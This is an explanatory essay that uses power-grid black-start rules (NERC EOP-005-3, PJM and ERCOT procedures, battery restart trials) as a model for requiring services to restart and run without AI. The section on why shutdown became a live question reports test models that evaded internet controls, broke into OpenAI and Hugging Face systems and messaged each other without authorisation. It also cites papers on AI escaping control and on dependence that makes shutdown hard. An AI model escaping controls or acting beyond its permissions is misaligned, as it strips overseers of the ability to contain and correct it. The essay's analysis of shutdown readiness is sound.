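# Grid black-start requirements as a model for restoring infrastructure without AI

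## Black start and the case of losing all AI

A black start is the procedure for restarting an electric power system after a total blackout, beginning with generating units that need no outside electricity. Power companies plan for it because most power stations cannot start by themselves. *Hydropower Plants as Black Start Resources* (Gracia, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists some of the electrically powered equipment that a generating unit needs to start or keep running: oil pumps, gas compressors, draft fans, coal pulverizers, controls, sensors and switchgear. Most conventional generators also need a current to create their internal magnetic field before they can produce electricity. A station that has tripped normally takes this power from the surrounding grid, which cannot supply it after a widespread blackout.

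The power needed to start a plant varies widely by type. A nuclear or other thermal station typically needs 7 to 8% of its rated capacity to start from cold, a gas turbine 1.5 to 2%, and a hydroelectric plant 0.5 to 1%. A 1,000-megawatt coal-fired station therefore needs 70 to 80 megawatts, far more than the small diesel generators that stations keep for emergencies can supply. A hydroelectric plant of the same size needs 5 to 10 megawatts, and its water is already stored behind the dam. This partly explains why hydropower turbines make up about 40% of the units that American companies maintain and test for black start, although hydropower is only about 10% of the country's generating capacity.

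ERCOT's *Black Start* (2025), a short guide from the organisation that runs most of the Texas grid, describes the procedure. A small generator, often a diesel, starts a larger one. The larger one sends power to the next station along a chosen route of lines and switches, called the cranking path, and the operators connect a limited number of customers along the way. This creates an island, a restored piece of grid running on its own. Several islands grow at once and eventually join. ERCOT expects the whole process to take from several days to weeks. PJM's *Black Start Service* (2024), from the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, also counts generators as black-start units if they can keep running at reduced output when the grid around them fails, since they don't need restarting.

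Engineers did not always plan for black starts. On 9 November 1965, minor power fluctuations caused automatic controls to shut off a transmission line between New York State and Ontario. Within 20 minutes, 30 million customers had lost power, some of them for up to 13 hours. Gracia and colleagues quote the Federal Power Commission's report, which found that "little thought had been given in many instances" to how a station on a large interconnected network would shut down safely and restart without power from that network. The stations' dependence on one another had grown with the interconnected grid without anyone deciding on it, and the blackout exposed it. People who worry about AI in essential services fear that roughly the same thing could happen with AI.

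### Who does what

In North America, several organisations share the work of a restart. The generator operator runs the power station and keeps the procedures for starting its black-start units. The transmission operator runs the high-voltage network in an area and owns the restoration plan, which sets out the units, cranking paths, limits and procedures. A reliability coordinator oversees several transmission operators and approves their restoration plans. It has the widest view of the grid and the highest operating authority over it.

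The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops reliability standards for the high-voltage system, and the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. In *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2010), for example, FERC proposed to approve three NERC standards on emergency planning and restoration. Approved standards bind the users, owners and operators of the US bulk power system. FERC can also order NERC to submit a new or modified standard, according to a NERC filing. NERC delegates enforcement to six Regional Entities, each responsible for its own territory. NERC and the Regional Entities collaborated with FERC staff on *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a study of whether black-start units would be ready in extreme cold.

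NERC calls such a unit a Blackstart Resource. According to the glossary in FERC (2017), a joint staff study of restoration without control-room computers, the unit must be able to start without support from the system, or to stay energised when cut off from it. It must also meet the transmission operator's needs for power and for control of frequency and voltage, and the operator must have included it in the restoration plan. A hydroelectric station that could start alone is therefore not a Blackstart Resource if no plan names it. The status requires both a physical capability and a written commitment to use it, and a particular company is answerable for each.

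### Control rooms, manual operation and AI-off operation

Operators monitor and control the grid mostly from a distance. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) shows the control room the state of remote equipment and lets staff switch it from there. An energy management system (EMS) is control-room software that analyses the state of the grid and helps keep generation and demand in balance. For example, an operator can see through SCADA that a circuit breaker in a distant substation is open, use the EMS to help judge whether to close it, and then close it through SCADA.

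Manual operation means working without remote or automatic control. Gracia and colleagues write that a utility may send linemen, electricians and operators to the most important substations if it doubts its SCADA during a restoration. These workers read the gauges on the local panels, report the readings to the control centre, and open or close breakers on its instructions. When FERC (2016) announced a joint review of nine utilities' restoration plans, it advised companies to plan for losing SCADA and other sources of data. The 2017 study followed from that review.

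AI-off operation means running a service with every AI system it uses disabled, whether the AI is on the premises or supplied over a network. SCADA and EMS software need not contain any AI, so a control room with all its screens working can be in AI-off operation, provided that none of the systems it uses relies on an AI model. Conversely, a crew throwing switches by hand on radioed instructions is in manual operation, but the utility is not AI-off if a model in a distant data centre worked out the switching order. A procedure for losing SCADA is therefore good evidence about AI-off operation only after someone has checked whether anything else it uses depends on AI.

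### Why shutdown became a live question

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and dates the agents' first unauthorised message to one another to 12 May, more than two months before the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover the attack. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government order a company to shut down a model.

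Stopping those agents put no public service at risk. OpenAI stopped the test runs and quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible, which was internal to the company, so no hospital or water utility could have come to rely on it. A case from the previous month is closer to the problem of a service losing AI it depends on. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later in June. A service that buys its AI from another company can therefore lose it for reasons that have nothing to do with the service, or even with a dangerous AI.

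Press coverage of the kill-switch debate soon raised the same worry. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, who expects that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the workflows built on it "could be disrupted overnight". IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* makes a similar point about critical services that rely on AI, and The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) adds that daily life could be disrupted because power grids and financial systems are so interconnected. Nobody has yet had to test these expectations on a whole grid. Still, an order to switch off AI is usable only if the services people depend on can keep running without it, or can restart without it after they stop.

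Two research papers describe how this could fail without anybody losing formal control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, yet find stopping it increasingly hard because it has no workable alternative. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which uses a safety-engineering method that treats accidents as failures of control, lists the same problem as a distinct cause, in which the people in charge see that they should take an AI system offline but are unwilling to do it. The paper attributes that unwillingness to several kinds of dependence, including operational (essential services would suffer), economic or political (revenue or powerful investors would suffer), and psychological (decision-makers have staked their reputations on the project).

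A duty to be able to restore service without AI would directly address operational dependence, but it would not change investors' interests or the reputations at stake. Of these, operational dependence is probably the hardest to argue with in an emergency, because an official asked to sign a shutdown order would also be told that the water will stop.

The first of these papers also lists independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested transition procedures as measures that would help. A black-start regime for power grids has largely the same parts: units that can start unaided, trained staff and a tested plan. No published proposal appears to work out this comparison in full. The AI-off restoration duty, meaning a legal duty to be able to restart and run a service in AI-off operation, is therefore hypothetical, and the black-start rules are the nearest working model for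 building it.

### The circle

Services are circularly dependent when each needs another of them before it can start. Power engineers know this problem from natural gas. A gas-fired station needs a pressurised pipeline, and the compressors that maintain the pressure commonly run on electricity. ERCOT has a standing group in which grid operators, black-start generators and pipeline companies plan how to get power to the right gas facilities in a blackout.

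AI could create this kind of circular dependency in two ways. First, if the tools people would use to restore a service after an AI shutdown themselves rely on AI, the shutdown disables the recovery as well. Second, some ways of stopping an AI involve disrupting infrastructure that everyone else needs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that containing an AI that has escaped control means targeting the infrastructure it runs on, and lists power generation and distribution among the targets, along with data centres and networks. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as fairly straightforward. It leaves open whether shutdown is feasible at all in harder cases, and the last resorts it suggests for further research include shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

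Suppose a government did that. It would have deliberately left itself with a dead grid and no AI at the same time. The transmission operators would turn to their restoration plans, but the restart would stall if those plans, or the telephone network or fuel deliveries behind them, needed an AI service. Pressure to bring the AI back would rise by the hour, and the government might well reverse its order. A blackout and the loss of AI could also coincide by accident. The same paper warns that AI systems may set off cascading failures in power grids and supply chains. If a malfunctioning AI brought down the grid, the authorities might have to disable it before they could safely restart anything.

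Whether this circular dependency exists today depends on where operators have put AI, and the general warnings don't establish that. The black-start model is attractive because it deals with such dependencies without removing them. In Texas, for example, gas and electricity still depend on each other. Power engineers look for one element that can start without the others, such as a hydroelectric turbine with a small diesel generator, write it into a plan, and restore the rest of the system from there.

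### Stopping, restarting and running

The ability to switch AI off is better treated as three abilities, which different people hold and which can exist separately, though much of the public argument treats it as one.

The kill-switch bills are about stopping an AI system, which falls mainly on the developer and whoever owns the computers. Even a successful stop can leave all the work of recovery still to do. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article in Gulf News, gives the example of an AI agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, and the business still has to find out whether the money has moved and whether it can get it back.

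The operator of a service is responsible for restarting it without AI. Black-start rules address this ability for electricity, but they cover only part of the recovery. NERC's *Reliability Standard EOP-005-3* ends the restoration plan when the need to control frequency or voltage no longer determines which load operators reconnect next. The grid is then stable enough to rebuild in an ordinary way, but many customers may still be without power, and the markets that normally determine which stations run may still be closed. ERCOT lists reopening its real-time market as the final step.

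Operators would also have to run the service without AI for weeks, handling shift rotas, maintenance and billing with tired staff. Utilities have considered a version of this problem for their own control systems. NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017), a reference document from a forum of transmission companies, addresses how utilities would keep operating after losing both their primary and backup SCADA and EMS. The industry calls this idea a "spare tire".

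A system with one of these abilities may lack the others. A coal-fired station can run for a long time on the coal in its yard and still be unable to start without outside power. A utility might restart its network by hand over a few days but lack the people to staff its substations for a month. The difference between restarting and running also matters more for AI than for electricity. A black start restores the missing electricity, so every pump and computer on the grid can then go back to normal. After an AI shutdown, the AI has to stay off for as long as the order lasts, and operators have to keep the restored service running without it.

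## How a dead grid is restarted

Restarting a grid is easier if a neighbouring one is still running. Operators can then import power, energise the main high-voltage lines first and work down to stations and customers, a method called top-down restoration. If no neighbour can help, they have to work from the bottom up, using Blackstart Resources to power separate sections of the grid, called islands, and then expanding them. PJM teaches its operators that company restoration plans should be based on the bottom-up method because it is the only one that works in a complete shutdown without outside help.

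PJM (2026) sets out the sequence in the manual that serves as its restoration plan. Each company that owns transmission lines in PJM's area carries out its own approved plan. PJM coordinates these companies and takes over once enough of the grid is back.

### Finding out what still works

Operators first have to find out what equipment still works, which is hard to tell from the control-room screens. A collapsing grid sets off a flood of alarms, and the position of a circuit breaker does not show whether the line behind it is sound. A breaker may be open because of a short circuit, or because a protective relay, the device that opens the breaker when it detects a fault, tripped a healthy line as power swung back and forth during the collapse. Equipment behind a closed breaker may have failed after the power went off. PJM therefore sends field staff to confirm what SCADA shows, and it collects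 a report from every power station before anyone starts a unit.

Substation batteries run down while the grid is being restarted. They power the relays, the breaker controls and the terminal that links each substation to SCADA. PJM requires at least eight hours of battery supply at substations on the main network and 24 hours of backup power at control centres. Some equipment fails sooner. Breakers insulated with the gas SF6 need mains power to keep the gas at the right temperature and pressure, and normally become inoperable one to six hours after losing it. PJM warns that this can happen within 30 minutes in cold weather.

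Once a substation's battery is flat, operators can no longer monitor or switch it from the control room, and its relays no longer protect anything. Operators therefore restore supply to important substations before most customers. They also have to choose how many islands to grow. One large island is steadier and usually quicker overall, but distant substations may run out of battery before power reaches them, and if the island collapses, the whole process starts again. Several small islands reach more places early, but their frequency varies more and operators have to join them later.

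### The first unit and the cranking path

Station staff start the Blackstart Resource from its own battery or diesel generator. They bring it up to speed and close its breaker onto a dead bus, a set of substation conductors with no voltage. PJM requires a unit to be able to do this within three hours of the request. Apart from a failed start, the main danger is that the unit has too little load to run steadily, so operators connect some load early.

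Operators then prepare the cranking path in one of two ways. They can open every breaker at the dead substations and close only the ones they need. This is simple and unlikely to energise a neighbourhood by accident, but it is slow, and each operation uses compressed air, spring tension or battery charge. Alternatively, they can open only the breakers needed to isolate the path. This saves stored energy, but the dispatcher must constantly track the boundary between live and dead equipment, and one mistake can put enough load on the island to shut it down.

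Overvoltage is also a problem on the cranking path. A long line behaves like a capacitor and supplies reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that does no useful work but raises or lowers the voltage. Customers' equipment normally absorbs much of it. With few customers connected, the generators have to absorb it instead, and the voltage rises towards the far end of the line. PJM estimates that a line supplies about 0.1 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) per mile at 138 kilovolts, 0.3 at 230 kilovolts and 1.7 at 500 kilovolts. An underground cable at 345 kilovolts can supply 30 MVAr per mile.

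Operators counter this by holding the voltage low at the sending end, keeping capacitor banks off until about 40% of the load is back, and not energizing lines that will carry little power. They try to keep voltages between 90 and 105% of normal. PJM's rule of thumb for the largest lines is 30 megawatts of generating capacity per mile, so a 100-megawatt unit could not support four miles of 500-kilovolt line. This is a good reason to build early cranking paths at lower voltages.

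When power reaches the next station, its staff energise the pumps, fans and other auxiliary equipment in steps. Units that are still hot and can return within four hours go first. During a delay, fuel oil can congeal, and a turbine shaft can bend if nothing turns it while it cools. PJM ranks a neighbouring company's request for cranking power above the supplying company's own customers, since every restarted station makes the rest of the restoration easier.

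### Adding load without losing the island

Operators reconnect customers in blocks, because each block slows the generators and the generators' speed sets the grid's frequency. For the first moment after a breaker closes, the extra power comes out of the energy of the spinning machines. The frequency then falls at an initial rate of

df/dt = f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

where:

- df/dt is the rate of fall in hertz per second;
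- f₀ is the normal frequency, 60 hertz in North America;
- ΔP is the added load in megawatts that the turbines are not yet supplying;
- S is the combined rating of the connected generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA);
- H is the inertia constant in seconds, meaning the energy stored in the rotating machines at normal speed divided by S.

The factor of 2 is there because the stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so losing 1% of speed releases about 2% of the energy.

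If a single 100 MVA unit with H = 4 seconds picks up 5 megawatts of load, its frequency falls at 60 × 5 / (2 × 4 × 100), or 0.375 hertz per second. Without intervention, the frequency would reach 57.5 hertz in about seven seconds, where PJM expects generators to trip to protect their turbine blades from vibration. On a grid with a thousand times as much generation connected, the same 5 megawatts would make the frequency fall a thousandth as fast.

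When added load slows a generator, its governor feeds the turbine more steam, water or fuel. This stops the fall in frequency within seconds but leaves the frequency a little lower than before. PJM estimates the settled drop by dividing the added load by the connected capacity and multiplying by the governor's droop, which is the drop in frequency that would take a unit from no output to full output. A common droop setting is 5% of 60 hertz, or 3 hertz. If a 100 MVA unit is treated as 100 megawatts of capacity, adding a 5-megawatt block of load lowers the frequency by 5/100 × 3, or 0.15 hertz.

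PJM's training material limits each block of load to 5% of the synchronised generating capacity, and the block in the example is exactly 5%. For a given H, this also limits how fast the frequency initially falls. In an island of any size, adding a 5% block at 60 hertz causes an initial fall of 1.5/H hertz per second, which is 0.375 when H is 4.

Operators should also restore large blocks only if the frequency will stay at 59.90 hertz or higher, so they have to raise it before they close the breaker. An exercise in PJM's *System Restoration* (2025), a student guide, has an island with 1,500 megawatts of capacity running at 59.9 hertz. The 5% rule allows a 75-megawatt block, but restoring it would lower the frequency to 59.75 hertz. The operators would first have to raise the frequency to 60.05 hertz.

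The margin under the 5% rule depends on the type of plant. PJM's manual estimates that a steam unit can take on load equal to 5% of its rating at once before the frequency falls below a safe level, compared with 15% for hydro and 25% for a combustion turbine. A steam unit alone on an island therefore has almost no margin. Many plants also have control systems, fitted mainly for efficiency, that restrict the movement of the turbine valves and so usually weaken the response to a falling frequency. During a restoration, staff must run the plant in a mode that leaves the governor free to act.

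The block of load may also be much larger than the operator expects. Refrigerators, heaters and pumps normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage they all start together. The current can briefly reach ten times its normal level, according to PJM. It falls to about double within two to four seconds and can then stay at 150 to 200% of normal for half an hour. A feeder that carried 5 megawatts before the blackout might therefore draw roughly 10. On the 100 MVA unit, that block would be twice the permitted size, and frequency would initially fall at 0.75 hertz per second. To add 5 megawatts safely, the operator would have to pick a feeder that normally carries about 2.5 to 3.3.

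Each island must also be able to survive the loss of its largest source of power. PJM gives the example of an island with 300 megawatts of steam capacity, 400 of combustion turbines and 100 of hydro. Applying the pick-up percentages gives 15 + 100 + 15, or 130 megawatts of automatic response. If the largest source is a 100-megawatt steam unit, losing it removes its 5 megawatts of response, leaving 125. Relays that automatically disconnect 50 megawatts of customer demand when the frequency drops bring the reserve to 175.

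Although useful, those relays trip so often on a small island that operators avoid reconnecting the customers behind them early. If too many trip at once, the frequency can rise so far that generators shut down for running too fast. If the frequency falls to 59.5 hertz, operators may have to disconnect customers themselves. As a rule, shedding about 6% of a small island's load raises its frequency by 1 hertz.

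### Nuclear stations and joined islands

A nuclear station draws power from the grid during most of a restart instead of supplying it. Its fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down and has to be cooled. The station has diesel generators for this, but PJM aims to restore outside power within four hours, even to reactors that were already off before the blackout. A black-start unit that takes the full three hours allowed may be too slow to meet that target, so PJM can require some units to start faster.

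The reactors need at least two independent outside power sources, steady frequency and adequate voltage before they can restart. They normally return 24 to 48 hours after a controlled shutdown, so companies have to plan to restore their customers without them.

A single switching error does the most harm when two islands are being joined. If their frequencies, voltages or phase angles differ too much when the breaker closes, the surge can damage equipment and black out one or both islands. Substation staff use a synchroscope, a dial whose pointer turns faster the more the two frequencies differ. Operators adjust the speed and voltage of the smaller island's generators until the pointer moves slowly, then close the breaker as the phase angles align. Some substations instead have a relay that stops the breaker from closing if the angle difference is too large, but it doesn't adjust the islands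 to match. PJM forbids joining islands without one of these devices.

After two companies join their islands, the larger company controls the frequency of the combined island, while the other keeps the flow on the connecting line to an agreed schedule. Joining two weak islands usually produces a bigger island that is still weak, so both must hold their frequency and voltage steady beforehand.

Normal balancing returns gradually. NERC's standard EOP-005-3, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, requires each plan to include a procedure for handing control back to the Balancing Authority, which keeps generation matched to demand. PJM resumes this role in its own area. If it lacks data, it starts by voice, announcing the total change it needs over a line that reaches every company at once, and each company supplies its percentage. PJM then restores automatic control of frequency, then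 of flows to neighbouring grids, and eventually the market.

### Which decisions need a computer

Much of this can be done with local instruments and a telephone, and PJM calls voice the most critical form of communication in a restoration. The division in the table is an inference from PJM's procedures, which are not sorted by the equipment each decision needs.

| Step | Local instruments and a telephone are enough to | Hard without computer analysis |
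|---|---|---|
| Assess the damage | Read gauges, breaker positions and relay flags | Combine hundreds of reports into one picture of the grid |
| Start the Blackstart Resource, energise a bus | Set speed and voltage, close the breaker | Very little |
| Build the cranking path | Switch in the planned order, check the voltage at each end | Predict overvoltage on a route nobody has studied |
| Start the next unit | Energise auxiliary equipment in steps | Reorder the whole sequence if several units are damaged |
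| Add load | Apply the 5% rule, watch the frequency | Foresee line overloads once power can take several routes |
| Supply nuclear stations | Confirm voltage and frequency at the station | Check, before a reactor restarts, that voltage would survive its tripping |
| Synchronise islands | Match the islands and close the breaker | Predict how power will divide across the joined network |
| Return to normal balancing | Share out changes in generation by voice | Run automatic control and least-cost dispatch |

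Computer analysis becomes more useful as more of the grid is restored. PJM notes that its software for predicting the overloads a possible failure would cause is of little value until most of the network is back. Until then, operators ignore its results or treat them as a rough guide, and estimate by hand how power will divide between lines.

Without detailed studies, operators need much more load in service before energising the largest lines. In that case, PJM's guidelines call for 30 megawatts of generating capacity and 20 megawatts of load for each mile of 500-kilovolt line, as well as 600 megawatts of generation nearby. A 50-mile line would need 1,500 megawatts of capacity and 1,000 megawatts of load already in service. With detailed information about the system, it would need 150 MVAr of equipment able to absorb reactive power and only 150 megawatts of load. An operator using the rule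 of thumb might therefore have to restore another 850 megawatts of load over smaller lines first. The main consequence is delay, and PJM accepts that some situations may justify energising a line before it meets every guideline.

The rules of thumb come from engineering analysis, as do the voltage limits and switching orders in each plan. An operator with a paper plan and a telephone is therefore still relying on computer work done before the blackout. If the damage doesn't match any case studied in advance, PJM tells its operators to modify the plan using professional judgment. FERC's 2017 study examined how well utilities could do that without SCADA.

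### Starting from batteries

The restart sequence was developed around synchronous generators, whose rotors turn in step with the grid, but in some countries these generators are retiring quickly. More than 12 gigawatts of them will retire from Australia's main electricity market by 2034, according to forecasts cited in *AR-PST Topic 5 Stage 5 Restoration and Black Start* (Grogan, Badrzadeh and Modi, 2026), a report for the national science agency CSIRO. Solar farms, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current by fast switching. Grid-forming inverters create the voltage themselves, but grid-following inverters measure the voltage already on the network and add current in step with it, so they cannot start a dead grid.

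Engineers have tried this on real equipment, at a small scale. *Demonstration of Black Start from DERs (Live Trials Report) Part 3* (2023), from Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, documents a British trial in which a diesel generator and a grid-forming battery energised transformers at two substations. The engineers also applied a 1-megawatt step of load to the trial network. NESO's *World-first trial brings renewables one step closer to restarting GB’s electricity grid* describes an earlier approach, in which a hydro generator in Galloway started itself and supplied the voltage to power up turbines on two wind farms.

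The Australian results are more ambitious but come from simulation. Grogan and colleagues found that a 400 MVA grid-forming battery could energise the internal network of a renewable energy zone, including transformers of up to 1,500 MVA, and reach the main grid 17 to 45 minutes after the battery was ready. In a representative case with two plants, restoring supply to the connection point and holding it for one to three hours used only 2 to 7% of the stored energy. This weakens the common objection that a battery would run flat before it became useful.

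Reactive power was a tighter limit than energy. Even with 1,700 MVA of inverter-based plant running, the simulated zone could reliably energise only about 200 kilometres of 500-kilovolt line, although a synchronous generator in the same place would have a similar problem. Inverters also limit their current during a short circuit, so older relays may not detect the fault. Network companies told the researchers that simulation could not replace controlled trials on live equipment, and the Australian market operator has asked for such trials.

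Using a battery for the first step of the sequence adds complex software to the step that otherwise needs it least. In a hydro station, the rotor's mass provides the initial response to a new load, whatever the control system does. A grid-forming battery has no rotor, so the inertia formula applies only to the extent that its software imitates one. Grogan and colleagues warn that poor coordination between the fast inverter controls and the slower plant controller could cause oscillations or wrong settings. They want operators to assess each plant with detailed, validated models that use the settings in service.

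Some projects add a layer of control above the individual plant. Partner News' *A world first* (2023) describes a British battery trial that also demonstrated a controller that automates creating power islands under an engineer's direction. This extra layer may not be necessary. In the Australian simulations, distant wind and solar farms joined a battery-led island without any extra system to coordinate them, because each plant's droop settings were enough to stabilize the frequency and voltage.

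A company would have to check the inverter controls, the battery management system and any island controller for AI before claiming that it could restart from a battery in AI-off operation.

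## What black-start rules oblige operators to do

American power companies must prepare for a black start. NERC's *Project 2006-03 System Restoration and Blackstart* revised four older standards, on restoration plans, coordination, regional black-start capability and unit tests, so that regulators could enforce them with financial penalties. In March 2011, FERC's Order No. 749 approved the main results, EOP-005-2 for the companies that restart the grid and EOP-006-2 for the reliability coordinators that oversee them, along with the definition of a Blackstart Resource.

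NERC asked FERC to approve the third version of both standards in March 2017. According to Mondaq's *FERC Adopts Updated Emergency Preparedness and Operations Reliability Standards*, EOP-005-3 clarifies which company is responsible for what. It took effect in the United States in April 2019, and British Columbia made it mandatory in October 2020. No later version appears to have replaced it.

EOP-005-3, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, contains 16 requirements (R1 to R16). Each has a "measure" that describes the evidence a company must keep for auditors. The table lists the duties that have a time limit.

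| Duty | Who carries it out | Time limit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the restoration plan (R3) | Transmission operator | Every year | Dated signature sheets, revision histories or receipts |
| Submit a revised plan after an unplanned permanent change to the grid (R4) | Transmission operator | 90 days after identifying the change | The same |
| Verify that the plan works (R6) | Transmission operator | Every five years | Documents such as power-flow results |
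| Test each Blackstart Resource (R7, R14) | Generator operator, to the transmission operator's requirements | Once every three calendar years | Dated test records |
| Train control-room operators (R8) | Transmission operator | Every year | A copy of the training material |
| Train field staff who have unusual switching tasks (R9) | Transmission operators and owners, distribution companies | Two hours every two calendar years | Training material and dated records |
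| Train the plant staff who start the unit (R15) | Generator operator | Two hours every two calendar years | Training material and dated records |
| Report a change in a unit's capability (R13) | Generator operator | 24 hours | Dated receipts |
| Hand over test results (R14) | Generator operator | 30 days after a request | E-mails or postal receipts |

### The restoration plan

R1 requires a restoration plan to contain nine things, most of which correspond to a step in the restart sequence. The plan must identify every Blackstart Resource by name, location, type and capacity, and set out each cranking path with its first switching steps. It must also give acceptable voltage and frequency limits and explain how operators will reconnect restored areas, supply nuclear stations and hand control back to the Balancing Authority.

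Under R1, operators use customers' demand mainly to rebuild the grid. The requirement mentions supplying substations, powering the equipment of stations that are restarting, and connecting enough demand to steady the generators and the voltage. An operator might therefore reconnect a district of warehouses before a hospital because the island needs a load of that size in that place. The plan applies only until operators no longer have to choose loads for this reason. EOP-005-3 prioritizes restoring the interconnected grid and does not govern the order in which hospitals, waterworks and homes get their power back afterwards.

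R2 to R5 require operators to keep the plan current. A company must submit a revised plan before making a planned, permanent change to its network that would affect its ability to carry out the plan. After an unplanned change, it has 90 days from when the change is identified to submit the revision. A plan could therefore include a route through a wrecked transformer for three months without breaching the rules. The transmission operator must also tell the other companies about changes to their tasks before a new plan takes effect.

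Operators must keep the latest approved plan in both the main and the backup control room. The measure allows either a paper or an electronic copy, so a company could comply by keeping the plan only on its computers. It would then lose access to the plan if a blackout also took down those computers.

### Checking the plan and testing the units

R6 allows operators to verify a plan by analysing real events, running simulations, or testing. Simulations must include both steady-state studies, which calculate voltages and power flows after a switching step has settled, and dynamic studies, which track frequency and voltage in the seconds after the switch. Whichever method they use, operators must confirm that the Blackstart Resources can supply the real and reactive power that the cranking paths need and can pick up the first loads. They must also confirm that suitable loads exist in the right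 places and that the generators can keep voltage and frequency within limits.

A transmission operator can meet R6 through simulation alone. This is reasonable up to a point, since a full live test would mean cutting off a whole region and risking damage to equipment, and a simulation can cover many more patterns of damage. But any mistake in the company's data about its own network carries over into the simulation, and a simulation is a poor test of whether a tired crew can find the right switch in the dark.

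The rules for individual units are stricter. R7 requires the transmission operator to write the test requirements, and R14 requires the generator operator to carry out the tests. A Blackstart Resource must show that it can start or stay energised without the grid, and that it can energise a bus. R7 requires a minimum duration for each test but gives no figure, so the transmission operator sets it.

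If staff cannot energise the bus during the test, they may instead affirm that the unit could do it, for example by checking that the closing signal reaches the circuit breaker. Normally a control blocks that signal unless the voltage and frequency on the two sides match, and a dead bus has no voltage to match. Staff therefore run the check with that control disconnected. The check confirms that the breaker would receive the command to close, but not that the generator would stay steady afterwards.

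Counting by calendar year also allows almost four years between tests. A unit tested in January 2024 and again in December 2027 would still have a test in every period of three consecutive calendar years.

British companies disagree about how much of the network a black-start test should energise. NESO's *GC0186* (2026) is a consultation on changes to the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for companies that use Britain's high-voltage network. One proposal would let some tests stop at a circuit breaker, without energising a dead section of busbar. National Grid Electricity Transmission, which owns the network in England and Wales, explained that the present rule causes difficulty because a single station feeding an isolated section may supply too little current during a short circuit to operate the existing protection. Engineers may then have to fit temporary relays, which can keep the station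 out of service for an extended period.

Several members of the working group asked for evidence that no other form of protection would be enough, and they disagreed about whether the shorter test would give the same assurance. Some also objected to draft wording that would require tests where "technically feasible", because a contractor might read it as an exemption. They thought a company that cannot demonstrate its service should not get a restoration contract. NESO replied that it wanted flexibility only about where the test ends.

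### Staff, contracts and notices

Control-room operators must have restoration training every year, but R8 sets no minimum number of hours. The training must cover the plan, restoration priorities, cranking paths, joining islands and the return to normal balancing. For field and plant staff, the minimum averages one hour a year. R9 covers only field staff whose restoration tasks are unique and outside their normal work, so a crew that would do ordinary switching during a restoration may need no special training.

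Under the measure for R8, a company must provide a copy of its teaching material but need not show that any operator can carry out the plan. Drills come closer to showing this, and R10 and R16 require transmission and generator operators to take part in them when their reliability coordinator asks.

R11 to R13 tie each unit to the plan that relies on it. The transmission operator and the generator operator must have a written agreement, or agreed procedures, that refers to the testing requirements. The generator operator must also keep written instructions for starting the unit and energising a bus. If it learns that the unit can no longer do what the plan requires, it must tell the transmission operator within 24 hours.

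This notice is among the most useful duties in the standard, because the company that relies on a unit cannot see its condition from outside. But an owner can only report a fault it knows about, and a diesel generator that nobody has started for two years may have an undetected one. After a failed test, the record must show which requirements the unit missed. The standard sets no deadline for repairing the unit or repeating the test.

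### Oversight and penalties

*System Restoration Coordination* (EOP-006-3), NERC's restoration standard for reliability coordinators, is meant to ensure that plans and trained staff are in place to coordinate a restoration across company boundaries. Each coordinator keeps a restoration plan for its whole area and must hold two drills, exercises or simulations a year. It must also ask every transmission operator and generator operator named in the plans to join one at least once every two calendar years.

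NERC grades each breach of EOP-005-3 by risk factor and severity level. The risk factor reflects how much the requirement matters to the grid. It is high for R1, lower for keeping the plan in the control rooms, and medium for everything else. The severity level reflects how badly the company fell short. For a company with an approved plan, failing to comply with one of the nine parts of R1 is a lower-severity breach, two is moderate, and three or more is high. Having no approved plan is severe, and so is failing to carry out the plan in a real blackout.

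The Regional Entities use both grades to set a fine, which under US law can exceed $1 million per violation per day. A company without an approved plan is therefore in serious breach even if it has never had a blackout, but a company that follows a sound plan does not breach EOP-005-3 merely by taking four days to restore its network instead of the expected two.

### What EOP-005-3 leaves out

EOP-005-3 contains no deadline for restoring customers. Leaving it out is defensible, because the time needed depends heavily on the damage, and operators who feared a fine might add load too quickly and collapse the island. But without a deadline, nobody has to decide in advance how long a restoration may take. A transmission operator could simulate its plan, find that the restart would take nine days, and still pass R6, as long as voltages and frequencies stayed within limits.

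It also doesn't require a live test of the whole plan. A company can meet every requirement even if its black-start unit, cranking path and next power station have never operated together. Larger live exercises are hard to arrange anywhere. NESO's draft *Electricity System Restoration Assurance Framework 2026/27*, which was open for consultation until February 2026, schedules field exercises involving the system operator, network companies and generators from 2029 onwards.

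The standard does not explicitly require a fuel stock. R1 requires information on each unit's type and capacity, but not on how many hours it could run on the fuel at the site. A transmission operator can address this in its agreement with the generator or by requiring a long test, and the standard leaves that choice to the two companies.

EOP-005-3 does not set a minimum number of Blackstart Resources or require a station's owner to offer one. A transmission operator may rely on a unit in another operator's area. None of the 16 requirements addresses whether the plan would work without control-room computers or without AI.

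### Great Britain's deadline

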